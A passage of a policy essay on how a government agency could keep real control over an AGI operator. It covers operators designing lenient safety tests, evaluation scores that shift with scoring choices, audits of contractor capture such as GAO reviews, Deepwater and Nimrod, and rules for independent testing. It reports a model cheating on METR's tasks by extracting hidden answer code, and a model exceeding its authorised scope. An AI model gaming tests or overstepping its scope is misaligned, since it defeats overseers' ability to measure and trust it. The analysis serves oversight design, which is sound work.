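An operator could do the same with a safety test. Suppose that 1,000 of 2,000 systems are safe, that the official approves a system only if at least 80 percent confident that it is safe, and that the operator wants as many approvals as possible. Without a test, the official is only 50 percent confident in each system and refuses them all. With a perfect test, the official would approve the 1,000 safe ones.

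The operator instead designs a test that passes every safe system and some unsafe ones. For the official to be 80 percent confident that a passing system is safe, four safe systems must pass for every unsafe one. All 1,000 safe systems pass, so 250 of the 1,000 unsafe ones can pass too. The official then approves 1,250 of the 2,000 systems, or 62.5 percent, and one in five of the approved systems is unsafe.

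It would be hard to fault this operator by auditing its results, because every system that failed really was unsafe and the operator described the test accurately. But when a system passes, the official is exactly 80 percent confident that it is safe, and at that level approving is no better than refusing. The test therefore has no value by the official's own standard, just as a deployment breadth of 60 was no better than refusal.

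Suppose there is also an independent test that passes every safe system and catches 70 percent of unsafe ones, and that unsafe systems that pass the operator's test are no more likely than other unsafe systems to pass this one. Of the 250 unsafe systems that pass the operator's test, 30 percent, or 75, also pass the independent test. The official then approves 1,075 systems, about 7 percent of them unsafe.

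This improvement can disappear if the operator is allowed to redesign its own test in response. The official's standard still allows 250 unsafe systems among the approvals. Because the independent test passes only 30 percent of the unsafe systems it receives, the operator can now pass 833 unsafe systems (250 ÷ 0.3), or 83 percent of them. The independent test reduces these to 250, and the official again approves 1,250 systems, one in five of them unsafe. Kamenica and Gentzkow discuss a decision-maker who has information of her own, but this result comes from the arithmetic of the example.

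| Tests used | Safe systems approved | Unsafe systems approved | Unsafe share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect test | 1,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Operator's test, which passes 25% of unsafe systems | 1,000 | 250 | 20% |
| The same test, plus an independent test that catches 70% | 1,000 | 75 | 7% |
| Operator's test loosened to pass 83%, plus the same independent test | 1,000 | 250 | 20% |
| Operator's test that passes everything, plus an independent test that catches 90% | 1,000 | 100 | 9% |

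The last row shows that a good enough independent test protects the official no matter what the operator does. In this example, the test must catch more than 75 percent of unsafe systems, so that fewer than 250 can get through. A weaker independent test helps only if the operator's test stays the same. The agency should therefore finalize the operator's test before the operator learns what the independent testers will do, which is a separate issue from who should design each test.

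The exact percentages should not be taken too seriously. The official and the operator have to agree beforehand on the share of systems that are safe, and nobody knows that share for frontier AI. Safety is also a matter of degree. An operator probably wouldn't calculate how lenient its test could be, but it might arrive at a similarly lenient test by trying several designs and keeping those its systems usually passed.

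Honest reporting is also a strong assumption. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that, in their setting, a sender who could distort or hide results would do no better, because a fully rational receiver would discount the reports. Real officials may not discount them enough, in which case dishonest reporting could help the operator.

The operator's advantage also depends on the official making a yes-or-no decision at a fixed level of confidence. Suppose the breadth of deployment instead rose in proportion to confidence, reaching 80 at 80 percent and 100 at certainty. The lenient test would give 1,250 systems a breadth of 80 and the other 750 nothing, for an average of 50. A perfect test would give 1,000 systems a breadth of 100, and the average would also be 50. The operator would then have no reason to prefer the lenient test, but it would have no reason to prefer the perfect one either. With no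 test, every unsafe system would get a breadth of 50.

### Two real results that depended on the scoring

Recent evaluations of OpenAI's models have produced very different scores depending on testing choices that outsiders would rarely think to ask about. Such choices can therefore matter in practice, even if an engineer would notice a test that passed a quarter of unsafe systems.

METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, measures a model's "time horizon", meaning the length of task that the model completes half the time. It measures length by how long the task takes a person. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on these tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways:

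| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest estimate put the model roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, while another estimate was 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. If an official had set a limit of 48 hours, the model would have passed under the standard method and failed under the other two.

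METR did not consider any of the figures robust. It still judged, from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art. It also noted that the wording of the task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so whoever writes the instructions has some influence over the score before anyone decides how to count the cheating.

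Counting cheating as failure is sensible for measuring how much useful work a model can do. It could be misleading for a safety decision, because a model that breaks into its own test has shown a skill the official should worry about. An operator that followed the standard method would be doing nothing improper, but the official might still underestimate the model's capabilities.

The second case concerns the harness, the software that passes information to a model and manages the model's memory. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) argued that the official harness understated GPT-5.6 Sol's ability because it discarded the model's private reasoning after each move and eventually dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long histories instead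 of cutting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested the newer GPT-6 Astra in September with both kinds of harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7 percent with the standard harness, which lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9 percent with one that uses OpenAI's own memory-management features. The harness mattered more than how much the model reasoned, since Astra scored 96.7 percent with OpenAI's features even when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

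OpenAI had a reasonable case, because an agency that plans to use a model with those memory features should want to know how the model performs with them. Testing for dangerous skills without them could also make the model seem safer than it is. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models under identical conditions, and the other to measure what a model can do with its developer's tools. It now publishes both scores, clearly labelled.

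OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the model's score as 99.9 percent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that people widely compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, even though Sol's score came from the standard harness and Astra's did not. TNW's own launch coverage had made the same comparison. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent, still a very large improvement over Sol. An official who received only the 99.9 and 7.8 percent figures would have two accurate numbers but a badly exaggerated idea of the difference.

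In both cases, an outside tester published the alternatives. When the developer also designs the test, they may not be published. OpenAI built a new evaluation of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised scope, and reported that Astra did so in 0 percent of cases, against 48 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards. That may reflect a real improvement. But to judge how much confidence it justifies, an official would need to know how often a model that exceeds its scope in real use would score 0 on this test. In the worked example that figure was 25 percent, and the result depended on it.

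### Whether an official who never refuses can still have power

An agency whose official approved every proposal could argue that the operator knew what the official would accept and submitted nothing else. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often a principal overrules her agents as one way to measure who has real authority, but they warn that the count must be corrected for self-censorship, because agents may not propose a project they prefer if they know it will be rejected.

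The deployment example supports the agency's argument. If the operator's ideal was 100 and it proposed 60, the official reduced the deployment by 40 points without refusing anything. A strict standard of evidence can have a similar effect. If the official required 90 percent confidence instead of 80, and only the operator's test was used, safe systems would have to outnumber unsafe ones by nine to one among those that passed. Only 111 unsafe systems could then pass, and their share of approvals would fall from 20 to 10 percent. If the operator submitted only the systems that passed, the official would approve every submission under either standard.

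An operator restrains itself in this way only if it expects the official to notice when a proposal goes too far. Suppose the agency's staff looked at the number of users but paid little attention to what the system was permitted to do for them. The operator could then propose a breadth of 90 with little risk of refusal, even though the official would have rejected it if they had understood it. The approval record would look the same as if the official had held the operator to 60.

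An auditor would learn more from what the operator dropped or narrowed before submitting a proposal, and why. The auditor could also check whether the operator's submissions changed when the official's standards did. If the official raised the required confidence from 80 to 90 percent and the operator kept submitting the same kinds of systems with the same evidence, the operator probably was not anticipating refusal, unless its earlier submissions already met the higher standard.

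Even when the agency's argument is correct, it does not show that the official made the decision. An official who wanted 30 and got 60 has limited the operator, but never had the chance to choose 30. If the official influences the outcome only through the operator's guess about what the official would refuse, the agency still has only the operator's options and fails GAO's test.

### What reputation, penalties and rival operators change

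Reputation can help an official who cannot check everything. Aghion and Tirole suggest that a patient superior who deals with many agents can become known for overruling them only on important matters. Agents then keep showing initiative on small matters and take more care over large ones. A government with one operator and a few major decisions would have little chance to build such a reputation, although refusing an early proposal that its staff fully understood might help.

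The operator's reputation gives the official only limited protection. Fear of being caught in a lie is a good reason to report results accurately, but the operator with the lenient test already did that. It could have a perfect record of honesty while one in five of its approved systems was unsafe. The official would be better protected if the operator's reputation depended on how its systems turned out after approval.

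The same is true of penalties. A fine for falsifying results would leave the 20 percent unchanged, because nobody falsified anything. A penalty for getting an unsafe system approved could change the operator's choice of test. Suppose each approval is worth 1 to the operator, and half the unsafe systems that are approved are eventually discovered. Passing one more unsafe system then gains the operator 1 and costs it half the penalty on average, so doing so stops being worthwhile once the penalty exceeds 2. If only one in 20 were discovered, the penalty would have to exceed 20. For an AGI system, the harm might be far greater than the company could pay, or might appear only after the contract had ended.

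Rewarding or penalizing a contractor based on outcomes may also lead the official to defer to it more. In the version of Aghion and Tirole's model where the agent responds to money, paying him for results the principal wants increases his real authority. He works harder to find a project to recommend, and the principal has less reason to check it. Deferring to such an agent is safer, but it does not help an official who needs to show that the decision was their own.

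Rival operators would directly address the monopoly over proposals. If two operators could each submit a deployment plan and the official chose between them, a proposal of 60 would lose to one of 55, which would lose to one of 50. If they competed fully, one would eventually propose 30. Romer and Rosenthal left open whether competition to set the agenda would work this well or would leave the proposer with some monopoly power. Two companies that both benefited from broad deployment might be reluctant to undercut each other.

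A rival would also have trouble writing a credible plan for a model that only the current operator had trained and tested. Since the government would own the weights, it could give the rival access to them for long enough to run its own tests, which might let the rival produce a workable narrower option. But giving more people access to the weights would increase the risk of theft.

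## Recognising an approval that has become a formality: findings from audits and inquiries

A signature doesn't show whether an official had a practical choice, so auditors mostly use contracts, working files and interviews to find out. By 1981, GAO had published 12 reports over 20 years that found consultants doing work it thought federal employees should do. In six of them, the work was basic management. GAO's reviews are good at showing where officials were in a weak position to refuse, but they rarely prove that a particular official gave up the decision. That is easier to establish after something has gone badly wrong, when investigators can concentrate on one decision and question the people who made it.

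### What GAO found in 108 contracts

For its 1991 review, GAO randomly selected 108 consulting contracts at the Departments of Energy and Transportation and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The contracts accounted for about $241 million of spending commitments in fiscal year 1988. GAO compared the work with OMB's guidance and the agencies' own rules, and discussed anything doubtful with officials and sometimes with the contractor.

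GAO had no concerns about most of the contracts. Under one of these, EPA paid a company about $100,000 to arrange conferences, copy videotapes and proofread documents. GAO questioned parts of 28 contracts, 15 at Energy, 10 at EPA and 3 at Transportation, but it seldom objected to a whole contract. In nearly all of the 28, the agency might have hired a contractor to get around a ceiling on its number of employees. In nine, the contractor may have cost more than employees would have.

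GAO could not say definitively that any of this work was governmental, partly because some contracts were for a company "to assist" or "to support" an agency, without specifying who would do what. GAO also judged the EPA contracts partly by guidance that EPA issued after awarding them. The sample was meant to show the kinds of work the agencies contracted out, so 28 out of 108 is not an estimate for the whole government, or even for those three agencies.

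From 1983, an Energy Department office in Albuquerque hired one firm to advise it on electricity and gas supplies, and in 1988 it signed a second contract with the firm, worth about $3.3 million. The contractor testified for the department and the Air Force at least twice in a New Mexico case about electricity rates, although the department's own rules barred contractors from drafting or presenting such testimony. It also proposed the work orders that would authorise it to continue working on the case. In Colorado, its tasks included developing the strategy for presenting the government's side.

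A Department of Energy official told GAO that the department kept control because one of its representatives had to attend every meeting with the contractor. But the employee who monitored the contract had several years' less experience than the contractor and was close to retirement. That employee was also the only person in the agency who knew the subject, though he or she had begun training others. The official conceded that contractors were "on the edge" of making policy. A representative who attends every meeting may still not know enough to disagree with the contractor.

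An EPA management contract worth about $9 million required the contractor to develop the criteria that the agency would use to define "inherently governmental activities" and to analyse how EPA might divide its work between employees and contractors. GAO saw a possible conflict of interest, since the company might later do some of the work it had classified as suitable for contracting. EPA officials said that they generally had controls in place and reviewed contractors' work thoroughly, but also that the agency lacked the capability to direct and monitor this contract adequately. The files contained no evidence of monitoring.

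A third case comes closest to an empty approval. EPA paid a contractor more than $130 million for work that included investigating hazardous waste sites under Superfund, the federal clean-up programme. It used the contractor's reports to rank the sites and choose a course of action for each. The files showed that EPA had given the contractor detailed guidance and modified the work while it was under way, but not that EPA had evaluated the contractor's methods or changed any final product before accepting it.

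By then the contractor had dealt with ten contracting officers and four technical representatives in four years. Weekly reviews had become monthly reviews, and then informal meetings or telephone calls as needed. EPA may have made all its corrections early and had nothing left to change at the end. It is also possible that, because staff changed so often, nobody at the agency knew enough to object. GAO could not tell from the files which had happened, and it had the same problem at the Pentagon's weapons test office.

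### Too few posts and too little expertise

GAO asked 48 officials about the 24 questioned contracts that agency headquarters had awarded. Their answers were:

| Did the agency have enough... | staff to do the work? | expertise to do the work? |
|---|---|---|
| No | 26 | 19 |
| Not sure | 10 | 14 |
| Yes | 4 | 10 |
| No answer | 8 | 5 |

Budget figures support the officials who blame a shortage of staff, although officials who want more staff have a reason to blame one. EPA's spending on service contracts rose from $130.8 million in fiscal year 1979 to $737.5 million in 1989, while its workforce grew by only about a third between 1980 and 1989. EPA budget officials said that OMB approved money for contracts much more readily than new posts.

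The 14 officials who were unsure whether their agency had the expertise to do the work may be more worrying than the 19 who said it did not. An official who does not know this is unlikely to know whether anyone there could properly check the work.

Hiring contractors can also make a staff shortage worse. The Energy Department's inspector general had too few auditors, so the office used accounting firms for audits, as the law allowed. Officials in its western region said that reviewing and monitoring the firms' work left their own auditors with less time for auditing.

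OMB objected to GAO's conclusions before publication, pointing out that GAO had not identified any contract in which a contractor definitely performed a governmental function. It also argued that civil servants were a safeguard because they were responsible for detecting errors and bias in contractors' work and did not sign it passively. GAO replied that many of the officials responsible for the questioned contracts had said they lacked the staff or expertise, or weren't sure they had enough. OMB was right about the lack of proof, but its safeguard depended on agencies having enough staff with the expertise to check the work.

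GAO's *Government Contractors* (1991) recommended that Congress consider letting civilian agencies manage within a budget, without a separate ceiling on staff. Nobody adopted the idea because, according to the report's status notes, Congress and the administration were trying to shrink the government and it was no longer practicable. OMB improved the definition of inherently governmental functions in new guidance in 1992, but the staff ceilings, which officials had described as the main cause of the problem, remained.

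The most relevant precedent for an AGI project is the Energy Department's contractor-run nuclear weapons complex. According to GAO, the National Research Council found in 1987 that the department had relied almost entirely on its contractors to identify safety concerns at its production reactors and to recommend what to do about them. The council attributed this to a marked imbalance in technical ability and experience. The contractors had large permanent staffs at the reactors, while the department had few people there.

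In June 1989 the secretary of energy said that his managers lacked the technical skills to run the weapons plants and were giving him unreliable information about the plants' problems. The information was too optimistic, so he was involving himself in every major decision. That was understandable, but it did not give him a better source of information. GAO cautioned that problems like these arose at least in part because the department had lost the ability to manage its contractors, and not necessarily because contractors had done the work.

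### Small studies behind large policies

A contract's size is a poor guide to its influence. In 1981 GAO drew on its earlier review of 124 Energy Department contracts. One paid $9,900 for a study of whether the department could control anticompetitive practices by petroleum pipelines, and Energy officials said the study was the basic document for their policy decisions on pipeline regulation. A rule requiring senior review only for contracts above, say, $100,000 would not have covered this one.

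A larger, $500,000 study examined whether the country should have a national electricity grid. Energy officials might make the final decision, but eight contractors did most of the work, and they included the utility industry, which had a stake in the answer. GAO concluded that this gave contractors considerable influence over the outcome.

The department's inspector general similarly found that many of the contractor's activities under a solar energy contract appeared to supplant policymaking by agency staff. Energy officials agreed that severe staff shortages might have contributed to improper use of contractors. But they denied that the contractors had taken over any decisions, saying that the programme's own personnel remained responsible for them. Both accounts could have been accurate, since the inspector general was describing who did the work and the officials were describing who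 had legal authority.

GAO randomly sampled 256 Department of Defense contracts for management support and consulting from fiscal year 1979, worth about $175 million. In 183 of them, or 71 percent, it questioned whether the department had enough capability of its own. One contractor reviewed which support units the Army would need in the first 30 days of a war. Another helped the Navy draft a request for proposals, evaluate the bids and negotiate the resulting contract. Under the same agreement, its staff oversaw other companies that were building aircraft.

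GAO's *Government Use of Consulting Service and Management Support Contracts* (1981) reports that many of the defence contracts had no competition and began as unsolicited proposals. In these cases, the company had suggested the question it was hired to answer. Defense officials expected reforms already under way to solve the problem, but GAO thought the officials had underestimated it.

In 1979 the Comptroller General gave the clearest early ruling on whether an official's signature is enough to keep a decision with the government. The National Center for Productivity and Quality of Working Life had hired a contractor to negotiate final prices with other companies before the Center awarded them contracts. A government employee remained the contracting officer and gave the final signature, but by then the contractor had already settled the main term of the deal. The Comptroller General held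 that this arrangement broke OMB's policy, because negotiating the price was inseparable from the contracting officer's authority.

An auditor looking for such arrangements first needs a reliable list of contracts, which the government has not always had. According to GAO's *Defense Advisory and Assistance Service Contracts* (1997), the president's budget reported that the Department of Defense had committed about $3 billion to advisory and assistance services in fiscal year 1996, while the department's own contract data suggested almost $12 billion for selected categories of services. GAO could not reconcile the figures but suspected substantial underreporting, partly because officials found the definition of advisory and assistance services ambiguous. Several officials said the definition was especially unclear for services related to research and development, so an AGI operator's evaluation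 work might go unreported for the same reason.

### Homeland Security in 2007 and 2020

The Department of Homeland Security began work in 2003 with urgent tasks and few staff, as a new AGI agency might. GAO's *Department Of Homeland Security* (2007) examined 117 contract work descriptions from three of the department's components. More than half covered planning, policy development or help with purchasing, all of which come close to inherently governmental work. GAO chose the documents by judgement, so the proportion cannot be generalised to the whole department.

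GAO then studied nine cases in detail, worth $82.1 million in total. No programme officials in these cases had assessed the risk that the contractor's judgement would influence the government's decisions. Most of the officials GAO interviewed did not know that federal policy required closer oversight of such contracts. They generally saw no need for it, even though they acknowledged that the work came close to governmental functions.

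The officials had good reasons for hiring contractors at first. The Transportation Security Administration had to set up an employee relations office for 60,000 newly hired airport screeners. Its officials said this would have taken several years with federal recruits. The department's headquarters had two people managing human resources for about 800 employees. It hired a contractor whose staff wrote job descriptions and signed the official letters offering federal jobs.

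The arrangements tended to outlast the emergency. In five of the nine cases, the original reason for using a contractor no longer applied, but officials extended the work or put it out to bid again without reconsidering who should do it. One order, worth $42.4 million, covered budget, policy and intelligence work for several offices. The department awarded it without competition, as a temporary "bridge" to avoid disrupting the work, then modified it 20 times and extended it for almost 18 months. When officials later held a competition, the original contractor won all six new contracts.

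A competition is supposed to show that the government has a choice. In this one, the company would have known the offices' needs better than any rival because it had been doing the work throughout, though the competition may have been entirely fair and the company may have been the best bidder. An operator that had run an AGI system for three years would have a much larger advantage.

At a U.S. Senate hearing on GAO's findings, the committee asked whether public managers or private contractors were in charge at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The department agreed with most of GAO's recommendations. Thirteen years later, according to GAO's *DHS Service Contracts* (2020), the department relied more on contracts for services that needed close attention, and had no guidance on documenting the number of federal staff needed to oversee them.

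GAO sampled 100 contracts from four components and studied eight in detail. In six of the eight, officials could not identify any specific oversight activity they had carried out to keep the contractor's work from becoming governmental. The department had used a risk analysis tool to decide how to divide work between employees and contractors, but replaced it with a shorter analysis in 2019. It rejected four of GAO's six recommendations. The two reviews looked at different contracts, so they do not measure a trend, but the department had largely accepted the criticism in 2007 and still had not fixed the problem.

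None of these reviews traced a contractor's influence to a harmful decision. GAO said in 1991 that it had not tried to, because much of the work was still in progress. Inquiries into two troubled military programmes did trace the decisions to their results.

### Deepwater: officials who knew about the problem

In June 2002 the US Coast Guard hired Integrated Coast Guard Systems, a joint venture of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, to replace or modernise its ageing ships and aircraft under a programme called Deepwater. As lead systems integrator, the joint venture determined which ships and aircraft would meet the Coast Guard's goals, made them work together and managed the companies that built them. Its two parent companies also stood to build much of the new fleet.

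The largest of the new ships was the National Security Cutter. *Acquisition of the National Security Cutter*, an audit published by the Homeland Security inspector general in January 2007, traced the main dispute to December 2002, when the Coast Guard's engineers told the programme's managers that the design was flawed. They feared that metal fatigue would damage the hull well before the end of its planned 30-year life. In March 2004 the admiral in charge of engineering repeated the concerns in writing. The programme went ahead with construction without resolving them, and later had to plan structural changes to the ships.

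The contract helps to explain why, because it reversed the usual roles of government and contractor. According to the inspector general, it gave the joint venture full technical authority over the design. The Coast Guard's engineers were only expert advisers, and the joint venture did not have to act on their advice, even when it was right.

The officials who approved construction knew of the risk, because their own engineers had told them about it twice. They had no corrected design to approve instead, and the contract made it hard for them to demand one. The contract does not fully excuse them, since they could still have refused to start building. But refusing would have delayed a ship that the Coast Guard badly wanted, which is the kind of unattractive fallback that Romer and Rosenthal describe.

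In a more visible failure elsewhere in the programme, the joint venture lengthened eight patrol boats from 110 to 123 feet, and their hulls began to buckle. The Coast Guard withdrew all eight from service in November 2006.

Deepwater's troubles also had causes other than the integrator's role. The Coast Guard had hired an integrator partly because it lacked the people to manage such a large purchase itself. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, it added new requirements to the cutter, and Hurricane Katrina later damaged the shipyard. Both would have raised the cost under any contract, but they do not explain why the engineers' warnings had so little effect.

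In April 2007 the Coast Guard announced that it would take over as integrator. Congress had already restricted the financial interests that integrators could have in the defence systems they oversaw. It then barred the Department of Defense from hiring new lead systems integrators for major systems, starting in October 2010. The Coast Guard Authorization Act of 2010 imposed a similar ban on the Coast Guard, with exceptions. A military AGI project might fall under the defence ban if the department classified it as a major system and gave the operator an integrator's role. An operator that only trained and tested a model might not count as an integrator, although it would combine design, testing and advice much as an integrator does.

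### The Nimrod safety case: officials who did not read it

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The British government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to investigate. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), blamed both the aircraft's design and the safety case that should have exposed the danger.

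BAE Systems, the company responsible for the Nimrod's design, prepared the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2005. A Ministry of Defence project team was the customer, and another company, QinetiQ, acted as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that nearly everybody assumed from the start that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for about 30 years, and treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this.

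By the critical meeting of August 31 and September 1, 2004, BAE Systems had left about 40 percent of the hazards "open" and about 30 percent "unclassified", often with only a vague recommendation for further work. At the meeting, it gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished the work and that they could sign it off. Haddon-Cave concluded that the company had deliberately not disclosed the scale of the unfinished work there.

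The project team could have discovered that the analysis was incomplete by reading BAE Systems' reports carefully, but it had delegated the task to a relatively junior person without adequate supervision. QinetiQ had not read the reports either. It sent an inadequately briefed representative to the meeting, asked no searching questions, and later supported the sign-off. The officials who accepted the safety case therefore had a contractor's assurance and an adviser's endorsement, neither of which was based on a completed analysis.

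An open hazard might have proved harmless once assessed. But the safety case had failed to deal with the serious danger that leaking or overflowing fuel could reach a very hot air duct in the same part of the aircraft. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified this danger, and that the crew would not have died.

Haddon-Cave blamed more than the safety case. The design flaws went back decades, to the original fitting of the duct and later modifications for refuelling in flight. The responsible organisations also failed to act properly on a warning in 2004, when hot air leaked on another Nimrod. He criticised years of reorganisation and spending cuts at the Ministry of Defence, which had shifted attention from safety to financial targets.

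The two cases would have needed different remedies. On Deepwater, the Coast Guard's engineers had the right information but too little authority, so more data would have changed little. A stronger right to refuse would not have helped much on the Nimrod, where the project team had all the authority it needed but did not use the information available to it.

The Nimrod case also shows a risk in Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal that an AGI project prepare safety cases. An official could repeat the Nimrod team's mistake by assuming that a new model is safe because earlier models caused no disaster.

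### Warning signs

An auditor could look for the following signs in the file on a scaling or deployment decision. None of them proves that an approval was a formality, and a careful official may approve a decision despite one of them.

- The file contains only one workable option. Energy officials used a single $9,900 study as the basic document for pipeline policy, and the Coast Guard had no corrected cutter design to approve. An auditor should ask whether agency staff could have produced another option, since a file can also contain two weak alternatives that nobody seriously considered.
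- Nobody in the agency could rework the analysis. Of the 48 officials GAO interviewed, 19 said that their agency lacked the expertise to do the contracted work. At the Albuquerque office, a single employee near retirement was the only person who knew the subject. In the invented case, the auditor could ask the six agency staff to recalculate one important result without the operator's help.
- The contractor set the deadline. The evidence for this sign is weaker, because none of these audits found a contractor dictating the date of a signature. Albuquerque's consultant did propose its own next work orders, however, which gave it some control over the agency's agenda. A 14-day timetable that came from the operator and that nobody at the agency questioned would be a stronger example.
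- Important questions were still open at signature. About 40 percent of the Nimrod's hazards were open when the project team accepted the safety case, and the Coast Guard began building a cutter before it had settled its engineers' objections. Some open questions are normal, so the file should show that the official knew about them and why they could wait.
- The independent adviser depended on the programme or had a stake in the result. QinetiQ advised the same project team that wanted the safety case finished, and the utility industry helped to study a national grid that would affect its own business. The source of payment does not prove bias, and QinetiQ's most obvious failure was simply not reading the reports. An auditor should therefore find out what the adviser actually checked as well as who paid for it.

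## Obtaining test evidence that the operator does not control

Independent analysis is work on the same question by people whom the operator does not choose, pay or supervise. It can still be worthless, as when QinetiQ endorsed the Nimrod's safety case without reading the reports behind it. Testers need access, time and skill as well as independence. An agency can secure these most easily before it signs the operating contract, while it can still choose another operator.

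The most detailed legal model comes from US weapons testing. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a civilian official in the Department of Defense, oversees field tests to determine whether weapons work in realistic combat conditions. The rules for these tests cover major weapons programmes and might not apply to an AGI system, but an agency could write similar terms into a contract.

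### What to settle before testing starts

Under section 4171 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, operational testing of a major defence programme may not begin until the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has approved the plans, including the funding, in writing. A company that helped develop, build or test the weapon may not help set the criteria for collecting data or judging performance, unless its only role was testing for the government.

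An AGI agency could copy both rules. It should still ask the operator's engineers to suggest tests, but independent testers should add some that the operator does not see in advance, so that nobody can train the model to pass them.

The rule on who runs the tests would need more adapting for AGI. A contractor's employees may not help conduct the operational test of its weapon, except to the extent that they will operate, maintain or support the weapon in combat. An operator's engineers would run an AGI system every day after deployment, so this exception could let them take part in almost every test. A better rule would let them keep the machines running but require independent testers to write the prompts, control the software around the model and record the results.

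Access needs the most detail. Testers should have the model with its safeguards on, to learn whether a determined user can get past them, and with them off, to learn what the model could do for someone who did. An operator might offer only the protected version out of caution. The official would then know how often the model refuses dangerous requests, but not what a thief could do with it after stealing the weights and removing the safeguards.

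Raw logs matter because a correct final answer can hide a serious mistake. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps), gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. Older methods would check only whether it booked the right flight. A tester has to read every step to notice a huge error along the way, perhaps that the agent used a stranger's payment details.

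Testers also need the right version of the model. For a deployment decision, this is the exact version that users will get, with the same tools and permissions. For a scaling decision, they may need unfinished versions that outsiders would not normally see. Section 139 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code gives the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation access to all the Department of Defense records that the Director considers necessary, and lets the Director send observers to tests. That access covers the department's records, but an operator might keep its logs on its own computers, so the contract should make the logs government property from the start.

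A short deadline can prevent an agency from getting independent test evidence. The Department of Defense may not make a final decision to produce a major weapon beyond a small first run until Congress's defence committees have received a report on the tests from the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. In the hypothetical case, by contrast, the testing has to fit a 14-day timetable that the operator proposed. The agency could instead start the testing period when the independent testers confirm that their access works, so that an operator that was slow to hand over logs would delay its own approval.

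The weapons law has a gap that an AGI agency should not copy. If the department decides to put a weapon into operational use before the production decision, the Director need only report "as soon as practicable". Under a similar rule, an AGI project could start using a system internally before the test evidence arrives.

After the tests, the Director analyses the results and gives separate opinions on whether the testing was adequate and whether it confirmed that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. This separation prevents a weak test from counting as a pass. The congressional committees must receive the same report as the secretary of defense, who may attach comments but cannot edit it.

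The money for the tests comes out of the weapon's budget. This gives the testers a reliable source of funds but gives the programme's managers a reason to want fewer tests, which is presumably why the Director approves the funding level and decides how many weapons to buy for testing. An AGI agency could similarly reserve part of the project's computing time for independent tests. It should pay the testers itself, whatever they find, because a testing firm hired by the operator has a reason to report results the operator will like, so that it gets hired again.

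### The Pentagon's test office and its own contractors

Congress created the Director's post in 1983. The President appoints the Director with the Senate's consent and must give both houses of Congress the reasons for any removal. The Director can give views directly to the secretary of defense without anyone else's approval. William LaPlante, a former head of Pentagon acquisition, defended this independence in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. He argued that the people who manage or build a weapon may not tell you whether you tested it properly.

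None of this ensured that the office reached its own conclusions. In 1991 it had fewer than 50 employees and bought all its contract support from a single non-profit organisation. GAO randomly chose seven assignments from a list of 44 that the contractor had worked on, and asked the office for evidence that its officials had applied independent judgement to the contractor's work. The office produced a separate report that differed materially from the contractor's for only one of the seven, an assignment on an anti-aircraft gun.

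Some of the gaps had innocent explanations. Officials said they had used two of the contractor's reports only as background, and that two of the testing programmes had ended before the office needed to act. But the office's report to Congress on close air support, in which aircraft attack enemy forces near friendly troops, was virtually identical to the contractor's, from its organisation to its conclusions. The office had added an executive summary but had not mentioned the contractor.

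The office later found papers showing that its staff had helped to develop that report, which may be why the two versions matched. The Department of Defense denied that sparse documentation suggested a contractor was doing governmental work, and GAO could not determine whether the relationship was proper. Because the contractor had not built the aircraft, it was surely a better judge of them than their manufacturers. But Congress could not tell whose judgement it was reading, and GAO called the omission misleading.

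More recently, the office has been short of staff. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its civilian staff to 30. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) reports 94 employees before the cut and 45 after, including 15 service members. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) instead lists 126 civilian positions before the cut, 106 of them filled. Hegseth also ended contractor support within seven days, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

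Hegseth said that the office had redundant functions that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the changes would save $300 million a year. Former officials told Defense One that the quality of the office's second opinions might suffer but that safety might not. A year later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 programmes on its list. With 30 civilians, the office had nearly six programmes per person, compared with fewer than two when it had 106 people. The load on those who assessed programmes was probably heavier, because both staff counts include administrative staff.

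Some of the remaining staff told GAO that they now oversaw kinds of weapons they lacked the expertise to assess. They thought this raised the risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. Stopping work on one support contract also disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months. An AGI agency could lose access to its independent evidence in the same way if a single contractor maintained its test database.

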